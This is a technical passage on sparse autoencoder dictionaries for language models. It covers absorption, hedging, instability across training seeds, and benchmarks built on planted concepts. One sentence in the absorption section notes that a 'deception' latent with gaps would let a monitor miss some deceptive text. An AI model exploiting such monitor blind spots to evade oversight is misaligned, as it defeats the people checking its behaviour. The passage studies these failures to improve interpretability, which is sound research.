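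Leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also trained new SAEs on each part. These SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear error and 54% in the linear error, and the latents for the nonlinear error were harder to interpret. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer concepts of the kind an SAE can learn.

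A better encoder would remove little of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the directions fixed and used a slower search to find better latent values for each input. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more latents to be active at once reduced the nonlinear part. The ceiling on explained variance therefore comes partly from keeping explanations short, and a researcher can raise it by accepting longer ones. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little as the dictionary grew.

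A larger dictionary may also use its new latents for concepts it already has. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a cycle, and no single direction can capture a cycle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. As the number of latents increased from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly. Dividing a common circle into finer arcs may therefore reduce an SAE's loss more than learning a rare concept would.

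Michaud and colleagues worked out when this happens. Suppose the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n latents reduce the loss on a concept to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, a dictionary of N latents finds a number of concepts proportional to

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In a simulation with a single curved concept, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts.

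Nobody knows the true values of α and β, so it is an open question whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the SAEs soon stopped dividing the circle. Michaud and colleagues note that if real concepts have this shape, the problem may not arise. Still, the number of latents in a dictionary is not an estimate of how many concepts it contains.

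### Einstein and the blue square

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It had to rebuild each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using four on average. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

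GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then received descriptions of the parts and had to choose which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would give 20%. The test was fairly easy, however, because the four wrong answers were random latents, and "scientist" alone would usually be enough to pick Einstein over rugby. The second SAE also explained only 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, so although the parts make sense, they leave out almost half of what distinguishes one latent's direction from another.

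Many latents in the large dictionary seem to be combinations of concepts that a small dictionary lists separately. A few parts are enough to reconstruct much of a latent's direction, and those parts resemble the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. This is better evidence that a latent is divisible than the fact that its direction is a weighted sum of other directions, which is true of every vector in the space they span.

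Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why training would produce such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

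The sparsity penalty determines which dictionary has the lower loss. If S counts active latents, the penalty per input is 2λ for the six-latent dictionary and λ for the nine-latent one. If S adds up the latent values, the gap is smaller. Suppose the colour and shape directions have length one and are at right angles, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. The six-latent dictionary then uses two values of 1, which add up to 2. The nine-latent dictionary needs a single value of √2, or about 1.41, for its "blue square" direction, which is also scaled to length one. The larger dictionary has the lower penalty in both cases, even though "blue" and "square" are the simpler concepts.

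A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so the result depends on k. With k = 2, both dictionaries reach zero loss, so the loss does not favor either. With k = 1, only the dictionary of nine combinations reaches zero loss.

Four properties with ten values each need 40 latents if each value gets its own, or 10,000 if each combination does, so only a large dictionary has room for the combinations. Enlarging a dictionary to find missing concepts therefore also lets training merge concepts that a smaller dictionary kept separate. An engineer looking for "blue" in the nine-latent dictionary, for example, would find three latents for blue things but none for the colour itself.

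### Latents with holes and latents that mix

Sometimes a dictionary divides a concept cleanly into separate latents, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with two latents for the letter L at the start of a word, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. This split does little harm because the two latents together still cover the concept.

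Absorption is worse. In another dictionary for the same model, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active for most words that start with S but not for "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's, but its value was about five times as high. It therefore added about as much "starts with S" to the activation as the first latent does when active.

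To find out which latent the model relied on to name the first letter of "short", Chanin and colleagues deleted latents one at a time and measured the effect. Deleting the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, deleting it no longer had a significant effect, so the latent had absorbed part of the "starts with S" concept.

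The sparsity penalty also explains absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary that represents the two concepts separately has to activate two latents whenever the word appears. If the "short" latent includes the "starts with S" direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction. In the set-based terms of Zhang and colleagues, splitting divides a broad latent's inputs among several narrow latents with little overlap, while absorption removes some of a narrow concept's inputs from the broad latent that should also cover them.

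Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent dominates, so it probably misses some. None of the dictionaries recognised first letters as well as a linear classifier trained on labelled words, which suggests that training on labelled examples is still better for a concept one can name in advance.

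Absorption is especially dangerous because researchers usually name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Those inputs all start with S, and the S words that fail to activate the latent don't appear among them. If a latent seemed to mean "deception" and had similar exceptions, a monitor based on it would miss some deceptive text without warning.

Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces to the reconstruction term. If an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated concepts separately, it can lower the error by mixing them in one latent. Take the portraits, where beards and neckties each appear in half the photos and are both present or both absent in 95% of them. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and the SAE has room for only one latent. Ignoring the offset,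 a pure "necktie" latent misses every beard, so its average squared error is 0.5. A latent halfway between the two directions is exact when both are present and has a squared error of 0.5 in the 5% of photos with only one of them, so its average is 0.025.

To look for such mixing in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old latents had contained parts of the new concepts, training should remove those parts, shifting the old latents' directions along the new ones by more than chance. They found this shift at every dictionary size they tried, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it was much stronger in the small dictionaries. In one SAE, the existing latent that shifted most along a new latent for web page style sheets was one for the attribute that links style sheets to a page.

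So shrinking a dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and enlarging it does the reverse. Because of hedging, the latents of a small dictionary, which looked like the atoms of the larger ones, may themselves be mixtures.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Uniqueness is the easiest of the three requirements to test, because one can train another SAE. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

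An algorithm paired each latent with one from the other SAE to maximize the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner when comparing encoders as when comparing decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Training more SAEs helps only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent matched to it in another run had a similarity of 0.10. An engineer with only that other run might never discover the concept.

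*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 96 seeds and dictionaries of 16,384 latents for GPT-2. It called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a latent with a similarity to it of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares four kinds of SAE with a similar number of active latents.

| Type | Active per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
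|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, sum of values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Agreement is higher here than in the Pythia experiment, but the dictionaries are smaller and the matching is more lenient, since several latents may match the same one and only the decoders have to agree. The SAE types that reconstruct best also agree least. Longer training doesn't eliminate the disagreement. For TopK SAEs, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

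Most unstable latents seem to matter little. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions were more likely to concern fragments of words. An assessor should still be careful about ignoring them, because a latent that is active for 0.2% of a text hardly affects an average, even if it is decisive when active.

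The unstable directions lie mostly in a subspace of the layer that is similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same subspace but choose different directions within it, much as a plane has many bases. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. The subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, so knowing it narrows down the possible concepts only a little.

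Agreement between runs helps rule out meaningless dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, agreement fell sharply, even though the latents' descriptions could still score highly on an automatic test. But agreement doesn't show that a latent is right. All the runs share the same loss, so if it favours a single "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square", they may all learn "blue square".

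### Attempts at a better dictionary

Nested dictionaries, also called matryoshka SAEs, are the main response to absorption. During training, for example, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early latents have to cover general concepts without gaps, because the specific latents that might fill them come later in the dictionary. However, this increases hedging, since the first 128 latents are effectively a very small dictionary.

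In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues try to balance absorption and hedging by giving each level of a nested SAE its own weight in the loss. They used five levels of up to 32,768 latents, each with about three quarters of the weight of the next larger level. The resulting SAEs did better than both ordinary and equally weighted nested SAEs on several benchmarks, including how well single latents detect known concepts. Chanin and colleagues still expect some of both errors to remain, because no single weight per level suits every concept.

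Other methods try to make dictionaries from different runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues describe archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to typical points in the data, and ordered SAEs, which train progressively longer initial segments of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation. Their own method pools the latents from several runs, removes near-duplicates, keeps the 16,384 that reappear most often and trains them briefly. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. They needed only a modest number of runs, but caution that the result doesn't show that a single run could be as stable without reconstructing the activations less well. During the final training, some latents drifted back towards less stable directions, presumably because those directions improve the reconstruction.

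One way to choose between trained dictionaries is to compare their description lengths. Naming one of nine coloured shapes takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes the same number, 2 × log₂ 3. But the description also has to include the dictionary's directions. There are nine for the coloured shapes and only six for the separate colours and shapes, so the total is shorter for the dictionary with latents such as "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty wrongly favours the nine-direction dictionary because it counts active latents and ignores the dictionary's size. With a real model, the result would depend on how precisely the description has to record the directions and values.

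Identifiability theorems state when only one dictionary is possible, but they help only if their assumptions hold. Experiments with artificial data suggest which assumptions matter. Gerasimov and colleagues mixed 80 concepts that had their own directions with 20 that shared a two-dimensional subspace. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Chanin and colleagues, who used artificial data to study absorption, found that an SAE recovered independent concepts perfectly but failed when one concept implied another.

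The 2026 papers report completeness, but each measures it against a different target. Gerasimov and colleagues report explained variance, which was about 90% at best for the SAEs in their comparison. Stammer and colleagues, who selected small sets from SAE dictionaries, report how closely those sets match a classifier's accuracy. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the output error, given the activation error. These measures show how much a set recovers but not which concepts are missing.

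### No correct dictionary, or the wrong objective

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of SAE gives a unique and complete list of atomic concepts, and they recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Someone removing a broad topic from a model might choose a small dictionary, while someone tracing a rare phrase might choose a large one. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses. On this reading, it makes sense to ask whether a dictionary is complete only for a particular purpose.

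The other reading is that a correct list may exist but current training fails to find it. Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty and hedging from the reconstruction term, and changing the weights of a nested loss reduces the damage. Engels and colleagues suggest looking for alternatives to sparsity instead of building larger dictionaries. Leask and colleagues don't rule this reading out, since they are unsure whether canonical units exist, studied only two models, and didn't test the very largest dictionaries.

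The evidence that current objectives are flawed seems stronger than the evidence that no correct dictionary exists. The blue-square problem, for example, comes from the training loss and would arise even if the model computed colour and shape separately. SAEs trained with different seeds can also disagree when a correct dictionary exists. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, they disagreed about the 20 concepts that the experimenters had placed in the shared subspace. A further analysis of inputs with just one active unstable latent recovered some of the 20, so the usual training had missed information that was available. But a better objective would still need a criterion for choosing one set of directions in a shared subspace, and a real language model has no known set of true concepts to check that choice against.

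## Testing the methods on models whose concepts are known

Researchers don't have a list of the correct concepts for a real network, so they build test cases in which they choose which concepts determine the labels, or which directions make up the activations. They then check whether a method finds them. If a method fails this test, there is little reason to trust it on a real network. Success is weaker evidence, because the researchers also choose how the concepts relate to each other, and simple relations make the task easier.

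### Fifteen shapes, five of which matter

Yeh and colleagues generated images with up to 15 shapes in random colours and positions. Each shape appeared with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Every image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was whether shape 3 was present, and another was whether exactly one of shapes 4 and 5 was present.

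In this design, every combination of shapes can occur, and each of the first five shapes can change some label on its own, so by Simas's theorem there is exactly one inclusion-minimal complete set. The other ten shapes are just as visible, so a method could return them by mistake.

Each method had to return exactly five directions. The methods included the search that Yeh and colleagues train for completeness, and ACE, which clusters image patches and keeps the clusters that score highest on the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each direction and picked the shape the patches shared. Each student judged two methods, and each method had eight judges.

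| Method | Correct shapes out of 5 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for completeness | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE | 3.0 | 0.741 |

The scores in the last column don't require judges. Each is the average accuracy over the five shapes, using the direction that best detects each shape in an image. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

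Among the weaker methods, two of ACE's directions showed the same shape, one k-means direction showed an irrelevant shape, and one principal component showed two shapes in all ten patches. Each method had to return five directions, so every repeated or irrelevant one took the place of a relevant shape. The count of correct shapes therefore doesn't separate missing concepts from superfluous ones, or show whether a method would stop at five if it could return more.

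The comparison also favours the winning method, whose training uses the labels, while k-means and principal component analysis use only the activations. ACE depends on a sensitivity test that can miss XOR relationships, and five of the 15 labels contain an XOR. All eight judges saw the same five directions, so the perfect score doesn't show how often a new run would succeed.

More generally, a network trained on labels built from planted concepts may learn other concepts instead. The 15 labels nearly determine which of the five shapes are present, so an accurate network has to carry almost all of that information, but it could do so with detectors for corners and curves that several shapes share. Here the alignment of 0.98 shows that the layer does contain directions for the five shapes. Without a check like this, a method that returned corners and curves would seem to have failed even if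 it had described the network correctly.

### Planted directions and noise

Planting the concepts in the activations instead can avoid this problem. Niedermayer and colleagues did this to test their variance share. They gave each concept its own axis and built every activation as a sum of the concept directions with random weights, plus noise on all axes. They hid some of the directions and calculated the score from the rest.

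Without noise, the score equalled the share of directions that were known. It fell as the noise increased. With a fixed amount of noise, it also fell as the layer grew from 16 to 4,096 dimensions, and the drop became large at about 1,024.

A short calculation explains both results. Suppose there are n planted concepts, K of them known, in a layer of d dimensions. If the weights have variance 1 and the noise has variance σ² on each axis, the expected score is

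κ = K(1 + σ²) / (n + dσ²)

Without noise this is K/n. Each extra dimension adds noise to the total variance but nothing to the part that the known concepts cover.

A low score can therefore result from either missing concepts or noise. With ten planted concepts in 256 dimensions, the score is 0.5 when five of them are hidden and there is no noise, but also when none are hidden and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.21. Nobody knows how much of the variance in a real layer is noise, so we can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

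Niedermayer and colleagues also found that their thresholded score stayed closer to the truth when noise was high. But their test couldn't reveal the flaw described earlier because it didn't include random vectors. With ten equally strong concepts, five of them known, and no noise, five random vectors would also score about 50%.

The planted directions are all at right angles, so no vector partly represents another concept. The weights are also random for each concept, so no concept can act as a proxy for another. Overlapping directions and proxies cause most of the problems in practice, so an exact score on this test is little evidence of how well a method handles correlated concepts. The test also uses the true directions instead of fitting them to examples, and it never adds a superfluous concept.

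Even a small example with known concepts can have several minimal sets. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested their method on data with three concepts and three classes, each class corresponding to a different pair of concepts. If every image contains exactly the two concepts of its class, the presence or absence of any two concepts determines whether the third is present, so any two form a complete and minimal set for predicting the class. Their method aims to recover all three directions, which is the right goal for describing the layer but gives one concept too many for a minimal explanation of the classes. A test with known concepts therefore has to specify which of these two goals it is measuring.

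### Thousands of concepts in a crowded space

Language models probably represent far more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need many more concept directions than dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active per input. They matched each SAE to these numbers by giving it 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input. Nobody could do this for a real model, because the true numbers are unknown.

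When all the concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For one of these types, only three of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In a second version, some concepts occurred in about 6% of inputs and others in only three per million. The TopK SAE now recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Based on the stated frequencies, the rarer half of the concepts accounts for less than 1% of all occurrences, so a dictionary could omit these 1,600 concepts with hardly any effect on the explained variance.

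The same calculation suggests that the weaker SAEs did more than find the common concepts. The most common 9% of concepts account for only about 59% of occurrences, and so about the same share of the variance. To reach 71%, an SAE must also use latents that match no planted concept, or activate latents when their concept is absent. The recovery score would not reveal this because it uses only the latent nearest to each planted direction, so it reflects missing concepts but is unaffected by superfluous latents.

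Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also planted relations between the concepts. Their 16,384 concept directions share 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the concepts form trees. A concept in a tree can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings, just as a golden retriever is always a dog and never a poodle. Concepts across the whole set are also weakly correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are concepts.

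Each latent is scored as a detector for the planted concept it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences in which the latent is active. F1, which combines the two and equals 1 when both are perfect, peaked at about 0.88 for nested SAEs, compared with 0.974 for linear classifiers trained on the true labels. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision.

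Every planted concept is a direction by construction, so this gap can't be due to concepts that no direction can represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are the bottleneck. They also found that stronger correlations slightly lowered F1, while explained variance rose for most types of SAE. One type, which chooses its latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the concepts poorly. Crowding the directions more improved its reconstruction and worsened its recovery.

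Precision and recall here describe individual latents, not the whole set. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also calculate uniqueness, which is the number of different planted concepts that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Duplicate latents lower this value, but a latent that matches nothing well still has a best match and can count as unique. None of the scores measures how many concepts are missing. The average similarity covers only matched pairs, so the 12,288 or more concepts without a latent don't reduce it.

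Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody can set these numbers realistically in a test model. Real models may also have properties that nobody has thought to build into the test models.

### Checking the scores against right and wrong dictionaries

Researchers can also use planted concepts to test the scores they apply to real models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the data with 16,384 planted directions and added a perfect dictionary, made from the 4,096 most common directions and their exact values. A valid score should rank the perfect dictionary first.

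One widely used score failed this kind of test. To compute it, researchers train a classifier on examples in which two concepts always occur together, delete the latents linked to the unwanted concept, and measure how much of the classifier's bias disappears. At the usual setting of ten deleted latents, the perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deleted latents, SAEs whose directions were closer to the planted ones tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

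Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect a concept, did better. With four latents per concept, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true quality for the common concepts that the SAEs presumably learn. For rarer concepts outside the dictionary, which served as a negative control, the correlation was 0.23. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected the common concepts with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between its directions and the planted ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. Accurate detection by a group of latents therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has isolated the concept.

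Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores on real language models, using dictionaries that should be bad. They fixed the directions at random values in some SAEs and fixed the encoder in others. In a third kind, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They report that these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on editing the model's outputs, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both.

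Near-ties like these make the scores poor evidence that a dictionary contains the model's concepts. However, the third kind of baseline is less random than it sounds, because its dictionary can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction, while two random directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1.

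### Board games and compiled programs

Some tests use a trained model on a task with known rules, and the experimenters don't plant anything in the model. As Chanin notes, Karvonen and colleagues evaluated dictionaries on Othello and chess board positions, and Makelov and colleagues built supervised dictionaries for the Mary-and-John task to compare with dictionaries learned without labels. In a board game, the moves determine the position, so a program can label every square for every input.

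These labels describe the game, but the model may represent the game differently. For example, a model could record whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether the disc is black. "Black" is then the XOR of "belongs to the player to move" and "white to move". A dictionary with latents for those two concepts would describe the model correctly but might fail a test that looks for a single "black" latent. The supervised dictionaries have a similar limitation, because people choose the properties to label.

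Building a network from a known program would fix this, because the program specifies the intermediate steps as well as the answers. If the program computes b XOR c, the answer key contains b and c, and nobody has to infer from the labels what the network learned. But such a network may be unrealistically tidy. If each variable has its own coordinates, even a method that just returns the axes of the layer will succeed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to InterpBench, a collection of partly synthetic transformers for testing circuit discovery, but note that it isn't directly applicable to SAEs, which look for directions instead of circuits.

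### Hiding a concept in a real model

A practitioner who has a labelled set for a real model can create a small answer key by hiding part of it:

1. Choose a labelled concept, such as "necktie", and confirm by editing inputs that changing it changes the model's output.
2. Remove its labels, its vector and any synonyms from the set, and refit everything that used them.
3. Measure completeness again and apply the threshold that the full set had to meet.
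4. Ask people who don't know what is missing to search for it, and check whether their proposal agrees with the hidden labels on new inputs.
5. Repeat this with other concepts, with a concept the model ignores, and with nothing hidden.

Steps 3 and 4 need separate results, because a procedure may report a gap without finding its cause. The controls in step 5 show how often the procedure reports a gap that isn't there.

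The outcome depends heavily on which concept one hides. In the portrait example, hiding "necktie" leaves "beard" as a proxy, so completeness falls only to 0.9. The gap would show at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.85. If the two concepts agreed in 99% of photos instead of 95%, completeness would be 0.98 and the gap would not show at either threshold. The test should therefore include concepts both with and without close substitutes.

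Leakage can also hide the gap, as it did when Mahinpei and colleagues left out the sign of z. Repeating step 3 with scores rounded to yes or no would help catch this.

The reverse test checks minimality by adding a duplicate concept and a concept that the model ignores to the set, then running the pruning procedure. The procedure should remove the ignored concept and one of the two copies without lowering completeness below the threshold.

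A few successes don't establish a low failure rate. If a search finds all of 20 randomly chosen hidden concepts, the rate at which it misses such concepts could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. People had also already thought of the hidden concepts, which probably makes them easier to find.
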